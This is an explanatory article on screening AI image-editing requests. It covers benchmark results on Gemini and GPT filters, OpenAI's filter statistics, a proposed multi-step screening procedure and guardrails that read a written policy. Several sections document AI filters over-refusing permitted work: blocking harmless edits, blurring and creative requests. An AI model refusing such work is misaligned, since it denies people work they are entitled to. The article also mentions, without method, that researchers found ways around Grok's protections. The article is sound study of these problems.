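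The selection of pictures adds to this doubt, because picking those with the highest moderation-filter scores doesn't guarantee the clearest cases of hate, deception or spam. The filter can't score a picture for hate, so a hateful picture could get a high score only by also looking violent, sexual or suggestive of self-harm. The unsafe pictures averaged only 0.33 out of 1. The safe and unsafe labels don't depend on the filter, since they came from the original collection.

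### How much of this is a failure

EditSafetyBench counts refusing a neutral edit to an unsafe picture as a good result. Yang and colleagues admit that this is debatable, for much the same reasons that refusing to translate a hateful text is. Brightening a violent picture may do no new harm, but sharpening a hateful or sexual one can make it more effective when someone shares it again.

A newspaper has a good reason to brighten a photo of a shooting. A service that blocked every such edit would score perfectly on this measure but be useless to the newspaper, so Gemini's score of 24.2 percent does not mean it failed 75.8 percent of the time. The refusals to blur are stronger evidence of a fault, because hardly anyone would defend refusing to blur any but the worst material.

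The researchers scored whether each system accepted a request, without judging the picture it returned, so a system that accepted an openly unsafe instruction might still have produced something harmless. GPT refused every request to add unsafe elements but accepted a third of the requests to make unsafe content more prominent. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the refusals. That may be right, but half the pictures had nothing unsafe to emphasise, so accepting some of those requests could also have been reasonable. The scores also leave out any harm an editor adds without being asked. If an editor brightened a portrait and also changed the woman's nose, the benchmark would record only that the system had allowed the request.

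The researchers also tested how often the filters interfere with everyday editing, using 200 ordinary photos from another collection. Gemini blocked 3.6 percent of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to these photos, and GPT blocked 0.7 percent. The paper compares these rates with 14.0 and 11.5 percent on the main set, but those figures include edits to unsafe pictures. For the safe pictures in the main set, the rates were 10.9 and 7.0 percent.

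The difference is still large, probably because of subject matter. The safe pictures in the main set belong to the same 11 categories as the unsafe ones, so a safe picture in the violence category might show a boxing match. Over-refusal therefore mainly affects people whose harmless photos resemble forbidden ones.

The two American models are also dated, and GPT Image 1 Mini was a small model. OpenAI released its latest image model on 4 November 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). The results are good evidence of how such filters can go wrong, but the rates may be quite different now.

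### What OpenAI reports about its own filters

OpenAI's published tests cover more recent models but measure something different. For the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI then determined which of the rule-breaking pictures its filters would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
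|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one of the two | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Results from the standard mode show why it helps to check both the prompt and the image. Of the 685 pictures, the image check alone would have missed 87 and the prompt check alone would have missed 156, but only 27 got past both. Even with prompts written to cause trouble, the image check found 129 bad pictures that the prompt check had let through.

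In thinking mode, the model reasons about the request before drawing. The filters missed a much larger share of the bad pictures in this mode, but about 99 percent of all outputs were safe with or without it. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into a safe picture, so there were fewer bad ones for the filters to find. The remaining ones may also have been harder to recognise. A 99 percent safety rate can therefore reflect how rarely the model produces bad pictures as much as how well the filters catch them.

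OpenAI reports that 1.1 percent of such prompts in one version of Images 2.5, and 1.4 percent in the other, led to an unsafe picture that the filters did not stop. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same test was 1.6 percent, and none of these differences is statistically significant. OpenAI also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors.

The share of prompts the filters blocked varied widely by category. In the first of these versions, called Sunburst, they blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, and 0.5 percent produced unsafe pictures. They blocked only 11.9 percent of the hateful prompts, but just 0.4 percent produced unsafe pictures, because the model usually drew something harmless. Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing had the highest rate of unsafe pictures, at 2.9 percent.

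The low figure for hate doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the weakness that Yang and colleagues found. The words of a prompt designed to produce a hateful picture may be enough to reveal the problem, but when someone asks to sharpen a hateful picture, only the source image reveals it. The card gives no separate result for edits and instead groups "image-based requests" with religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and several other things. In that mixed category, 1.6 percent of prompts led to an unsafe picture.

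The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also omit how often the filters block harmless requests. OpenAI (2025) did track over-refusal in its March 2025 card for the model behind the Studio Ghibli trend. Even a tiny rate would affect many people. OpenAI reports that users make 4 billion images a week with its products, so one wrongful refusal for every 10,000 images would come to 400,000 a week.

### Users whose harmless requests were blocked

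Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied moderation from the users' side. They read the public policies of 14 popular generative AI tools for text and pictures, and more than a thousand Reddit posts about what those tools had blocked.

Users generally thought the tools were good at stopping obviously malicious material, such as explicit images and scams. They complained that the tools also blocked innocent creative work, refusing writers' requests over violence in historical or fantasy fiction and artists' requests over words with more than one meaning. Some found that the same request succeeded one time and failed the next, or that the outcome seemed to depend on the account they used.

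Users also had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. Most companies listed what they prohibit, but often scattered the rules across terms of service, help pages and FAQs. Refusal messages tended to be generic. Few companies explained how to appeal, and where appeals existed, they could be very slow.

In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complains that the safety system rejected a request for six images made through the API. The programmer claims that ChatGPT always accepts the same kind of request. If so, OpenAI applies different standards to the API and ChatGPT, which would also limit what the EditSafetyBench results for GPT can show about ChatGPT.

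Reddit posts can't show how common any of this is. People are more likely to write about a refusal that annoyed them than about an edit that worked, and their requests may have been less innocent than they make them sound. But the posts do show a problem that a test of filters would miss. One user wrote of being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it". When someone gives up on a tool for that reason, the developer records fewer refusals.

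## How transformation requests can be screened

Stricter filters alone would make more people give up on a tool, as that user did. A service can instead check for different problems at different points in an edit, and refuse only when a retry, a warning or a label won't be enough. The procedure below combines checks companies already run with methods researchers use to test editors.

1. Check the source for material that the service should never process, whatever the instruction. This stops the worst carried harm. The list should be very short, because a refusal at this point ignores the user's purpose. Its clearest entry is child sexual abuse material. Software can compare a digital fingerprint of the picture, called a hash, with the fingerprints of known illegal pictures. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for programmers, recommends such lists, along with classifiers for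 pictures that aren't on any list yet. Captioning needs this check as much as editing does, since OpenAI has caught users uploading such material and asking for detailed descriptions of it.
2. Judge the source and the instruction together, by the result they would produce. This addresses both carried and requested harm. A model could describe the likely result in a sentence, and the service could then ask whether that result would be more degrading, more revealing or more dangerous than what the user already has.
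3. Consider who is depicted and where the result will appear. This is mainly a check for requested harm. Software usually can't tell a selfie from a colleague's portrait, but it can often recognise that a photo shows a real person or a child. The service also knows whether it is about to post the result in a public thread.
4. Check the result. This can catch requested harm that the earlier checks missed, and obvious added harm such as unexpected nudity.
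5. Compare the result with the source for changes that nobody requested. This is the main protection against added harm.
6. Label the result if it could mislead viewers, whether the user or the editor introduced the misleading part.
7. Handle reports and repeat offenders. This covers all three kinds of harm, including cases that depend on facts no filter could know.

Judging the likely result of an edit is different from adding up the risks of the picture and the words. Yang and colleagues ran pairs of pictures and instructions through OpenAI's moderation filter. Unsafe pictures scored 0.195 on average with a neutral instruction and 0.219 with an instruction to hide or soften something, so the score rose when the user asked for a safer picture. They suggest combining a picture filter with a separate judgement of the user's intent, so that a service can allow blurring and block changes that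 make a picture less safe.

Researchers have already built most of what a service would need to compare an edit with its source. *DARS* (2026) describes a way of training image editors in which a model uses the source and the instruction to write a list of yes-or-no questions. These cover whether the editor made the requested change and whether it preserved the rest. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model should assume the smallest edit that satisfies it. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deducts up to five points for each item on a similar list and explains why. A requested change doesn't count as a failure to preserve the picture.

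A service could ask such questions before it hands over a portrait. A false alarm would do little harm, because the editor could try again and the user would wait a few seconds longer instead of getting a refusal. But the list covers only features that the model noticed in the source, so if it overlooks a small birthmark, the service won't check whether the edit removed it.

People without an account should be able to file reports, since the person depicted may never have used the service. CIR recommends consistent penalties for repeat offenders and temporary restrictions on new accounts that request many sexualised pictures. It also recommends safeguards at every point of access, including Grok's separate website. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two ways around Grok's protections that people were using to make sexual images of children. A company's own staff could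 presumably find such gaps just as fast, so someone should look for them every day.

### Four requests

A reporter uploads a dark photograph of soldiers guarding captured men and asks for it to be brightened. The service should do this because the photo is not forbidden material and the result would show the same scene. Brightening might make a prisoner's face recognisable, and the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from public curiosity. The service could offer to blur the faces, but the reporter should decide, because she may be trying to establish that a missing man is alive. A generative editor might also invent a badge on a sleeve or an object in someone's hand. The simplest protection is to send the request to ordinary photo software, which only changes the brightness of existing pixels, so the picture would need no AI label.

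Suppose a user has saved a colleague's portrait from the company website and wants to change her clothes. If he asks for a raincoat, the service can reasonably comply, but it should check that the raincoat in the result isn't transparent. If he asks for a bikini, the service should refuse by default, because it can't know whether she agreed. This will sometimes be the wrong decision. A swimwear shop would need a business account and written consent from its models. A woman who wants to try on a bikini in her own photo would have to prove that the face is hers, perhaps with a live selfie that she might reasonably not want to give the company. These burdens are real, but they are smaller than the harm to a colleague who finds a realistic bikini picture of herself going round the office.

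Someone uploads a photo of a friend holding an enormous slice of cake and asks for the words "Diet starts tomorrow" to make a birthday meme. The service should make it. The joke is cruel if the friend is recovering from an eating disorder, but nothing in the photo or the words would reveal that, and refusing all jokes about cake would be absurd. The service should be more careful if the user asks the model to write the joke, because the model could add an insult the user didn't choose. In that case, the service could avoid jokes about weight, race or disability unless the user brings them up. A label would be pointless on an obvious joke. If the user posts the meme publicly, the friend should be able to report it and have it removed.

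A woman with burn scars on her cheek wants a professional headshot. Her request is harmless, so the only risk from the early checks is a false alarm. For example, a violence filter might mistake her scars for a fresh wound. The most important check is the comparison between the edited image and her original photo. Before editing, the system should list the scars among the features to keep, similar to the descriptions Seo and colleagues added to their instructions. If the scars have faded in the result, the editor should try again, and if that fails, the service should tell her what changed. If she asks for one scar to look softer, the comparison should accept that change but still check her other scars, her nose and her skin tone.

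### When harmful edits are rare

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a service handles a million edits a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. That share is an assumption, since companies don't appear to publish the real one. The table uses the block rates that Yang and colleagues measured on ordinary photos for Gemini (the stricter filter) and GPT (the more lenient one).

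| | Stricter filter | More lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate for harmful edits | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Block rate for harmless edits | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmful edits blocked, out of 1,000 | 888 | 685 |
| Harmful edits missed | 112 | 315 |
| Harmless edits blocked, out of 999,000 | 35,964 | 6,993 |
| Harmless edits blocked for each harmful one | About 40 | About 10 |

These ratios depend heavily on the assumed share of harmful edits. If 10,000 of the million edits were harmful, the stricter filter would block 8,880 of them and 35,640 harmless ones, about four harmless edits for each harmful one.

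The stricter filter catches 203 more harmful edits than the lenient one but blocks 28,971 more harmless ones, or about 143 wrongful refusals for each extra catch. It is therefore the better choice only if allowing a harmful edit is more than about 143 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A fake nude of a real woman is surely that much worse than a refusal that makes someone try another app, but a rude caption usually isn't. A service should therefore set a different threshold for each kind of harm instead of making the whole filter stricter or more lenient.

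The table probably overstates how well both filters work. The rates for harmful edits come from openly unsafe instructions, and many harmful requests sound innocent. Gemini blocked only 24.2 percent of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. If half of the 1,000 harmful edits were of that kind, the stricter filter would catch about 565 in total instead of 888. The 0.7 percent rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about eight blocked requests out of 1,200. The true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

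A second, slower check can reduce wrongful refusals. Suppose the service sends everything the stricter filter flags to a better model, which clears 90 percent of the harmless edits and wrongly clears 5 percent of the harmful ones. The service would then block about 844 harmful edits and 3,596 harmless ones, stopping more harmful edits and fewer harmless ones than the lenient filter would. These percentages are invented, and the gain would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes. But the second model would examine fewer than 4 percent of all edits, so the service could use a slow one.

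### Guardrails that read a written policy

A newspaper's photo desk and a children's drawing app need different rules about pictures of war. An ordinary classifier has fixed categories, and changing them usually requires retraining. A policy-based guardrail is a model that checks a picture against a written policy supplied with it, so in principle the newspaper and the app could use the same guardrail with different policies.

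Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested how well this works. They used an AI editor to make 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures, one unsafe and one safe. In one pair, a weapon became a camera. People then labelled all the pictures under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every picture, while the strictest forbids even a kiss and rules out 59 percent of them.

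The researchers also trained their own guardrail, SafeGuard-VL. They first trained the model to describe harmful content accurately, because general models tend to leave out unpleasant details. They then trained it to judge pictures against written policies, rewarding each correct answer. In one example, the policy explicitly allowed guns in museum displays. An existing guardrail, QwenGuard, still rejected a photo of an old revolver in a museum-like setting, while a version of SafeGuard-VL accepted it.

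The scores are less encouraging than this example. On an established test with one fixed policy, the full version of SafeGuard-VL scored 72.2 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for the general model it was built on. But across the five policies, the best version scored 49.4 and the general model scored 48.7. The extra training seems to have taught the model much more about harmful pictures than about following a policy. Another guardrail, Llama Guard, scored 100 under the policy that allows everything and zero under three of the others, presumably because it approved nearly every picture.

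*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 28 policies for settings such as journalism, medical education, gaming and family apps, and 265 pictures, almost all of which are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Its main score gives credit only when a model changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes, so a model can't do well by rejecting everything that looks dangerous. A version of SafeGuard-VL scored 4.0 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 45.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 50.6.

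Song and colleagues' own guardrail, trained on pairs of policies that give opposite verdicts on the same picture, scored 72.1. It took about a sixth of a second per picture, compared with one second for GPT-5.4, so it would be fast enough to check every edit. It had an advantage because the researchers built its training data in much the same way as the test. It was right 86 percent of the time with policies similar to those in its training, close to the human figure of 88 percent. With unfamiliar policies, its accuracy fell to 70 percent, while people reached 90. A company that writes an unusual rule should test the guardrail on that rule before relying on it.

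Letting a guardrail reason at length may not solve this. *LPG* (2026) reports that models that reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on what they learned in training. It proposes a fixed sequence of steps in which the model must pick out the relevant rules and assess each one. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that the company's own policy-based guardrail can be slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Companies have such examples for nudity, so an ordinary classifier may be the better choice there. A written policy is more useful for rules that change often or need exceptions, such as those on violence in the news.

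Both picture benchmarks also leave out the user's instruction. They can test whether a guardrail correctly allows a war photo under a newspaper's policy, but not whether it would allow a request to brighten the photo and block a request to use it to mock the wounded. Researchers could test this by adding an instruction to each picture and policy.

### Letting people bar edits of their likeness

Screening would be easier if people could tell services in advance not to edit pictures of them. The controls companies have offered are mostly in the hands of someone other than the person pictured, or cover too little. Only the uploader can turn on X's setting against Grok edits. The setting is easy to find in the upload menu, according to Engadget, but X didn't announce it. According to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026), Meta's Instagram feature relied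 on an opt-out, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said that anything other than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable.

Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, argues for a "right not to be generated". He wants services to switch off edits of real people by default and to prevent sexual, fraudulent or impersonating uses of a person's likeness, even for paying users. Preventing those harmful uses is easier to defend than switching off every edit of a real person, which would also stop people from brightening their holiday photos. OpenAI chose something close to the broader rule when it launched its video tool Sora 2, restricting uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. This protects strangers without requiring them to do anything, but it also prevents people from using pictures of themselves.

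A register of people who object would be more precise. Each person would provide a photo, and services would check uploaded faces against the register. But the system would have to store the faces of people who want to be left alone, and it would produce false matches. If the software wrongly matched only one pair of different faces in a million, and ten million people had registered, an ordinary face would match about ten of them by accident. These errors could be tolerable in a register that covered only sexual edits, since few legitimate requests would reach the check. A register that also covered birthday memes would work badly because it would block many legitimate requests.

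People can also try to protect a photo before posting it, using tools such as PhotoGuard that make small changes to the pixels so that an AI editor will produce a poor result. *VETO* (2026) presents a newer tool of this kind and compares it with earlier ones. Human raters counted an edit as a failure if the requested change was missing, something important had changed without a request, the picture no longer showed the same person, or it had major defects.

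That standard is sensible for editors but weak for protection. An edit that put a recognisable woman in a bikini but badly distorted the background would count as a failed edit, yet she is unlikely to feel protected. The photographer or uploader also has to apply the tool before posting, so it can't protect the thousands of pictures already online.

### Edit records and watermarks

Two methods can help viewers find out that AI has changed a picture. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a record to the file that can list the tools and edits used to make the picture. The record's digital signature lets software detect later tampering with the record or the picture. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, puts an invisible pattern into the picture itself. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT Images 2.5 and acknowledges that there is no single solution to tracing where pictures come from.

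A C2PA record can list edits such as a crop or a colour adjustment, but it is lost if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the file's metadata. A watermark can survive both because it is part of the picture, but it shows only that a certain company's AI produced the file. OpenAI's card gives no figures on how often either survives ordinary sharing.

In the November cases, the watermark in Olivia Reingold's photo survived posting and helped readers challenge her claim, but the mark on Ro Khanna's photo led people to doubt the whole scene when he had only blurred part of it. A detailed record could have prevented that by showing that the blur was the only edit. But C2PA records can also include a small copy of the original, which in Khanna's case might have revealed the family pictures he wanted to hide. A service should leave out that copy when an edit is meant to conceal something.

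A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture wasn't made with AI, since some tools don't add one. Labels also don't prevent every kind of harm. A label can stop viewers from believing that a woman undressed for a camera, but the fake picture still humiliates her.

### Satire, privacy and models without filters

Screening can block satire and journalism, because both often need cruel or violent pictures. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 groups religious satire with compromising fakes of real people among the things it "should" protect against. The filters blocked only about a quarter of the test prompts in this mixed group, so this isn't a ban, but a cartoonist mocking a corrupt bishop could reasonably worry about the company's attitude. The risk to satire and journalism is a strong objection to broad rules on offensive or political content, where screening depends on guessing a joke's purpose.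 It has little force against a rule on sexualised edits of real people, which very few newspapers or satirists need to make.

Special access for journalists would help large newspapers more than a blogger covering a local protest. It would be better to allow most edits to political and violent pictures by default, and use labels and reports for those that mislead or harass. Some vicious caricatures will get through, but the alternative is to let a few companies decide which jokes about powerful people are acceptable.

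Screening makes a company inspect everyone's pictures, but for an online editor this adds little intrusion because the company's computers must process the pictures anyway. Keeping a picture, showing it to staff or reporting the user is much more intrusive. In 2022, The New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account and kept it closed even after the police had cleared him. A match with a known illegal picture is fairly strong evidence, but a classifier's guess about a new one isn't, so a trained person should review the new picture before the company reports the user or closes the account. Software can compare the source with the result without a human reviewer, and the service can delete both pictures afterwards.

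Tracking repeat offenders requires records of what people have asked for. A service could keep only the refused requests and delete them after a few months. That should be enough to reveal a pattern without storing every user's family photos.

People can also run some models without filters, such as the local version of Alibaba's editor. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests before they publish it, but people with enough skill can often remove those refusals with further training. This limits what screening can achieve, but screening still helps because many people use whichever tool is most convenient. AI Forensics measured a drop in revealing images on X in January, which suggests that many people didn't switch to the other tools that remained available.

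A platform can still check pictures made elsewhere when people post them, and can act on reports. It usually won't have the original picture, so it can't look for changes the user didn't ask for, but it can recognise nudity and copies of pictures it has already removed. These checks don't affect a man who edits his neighbour's photo on his own computer and never posts the result. Even where that is a crime, the police would have to learn that the picture existed before they could act.
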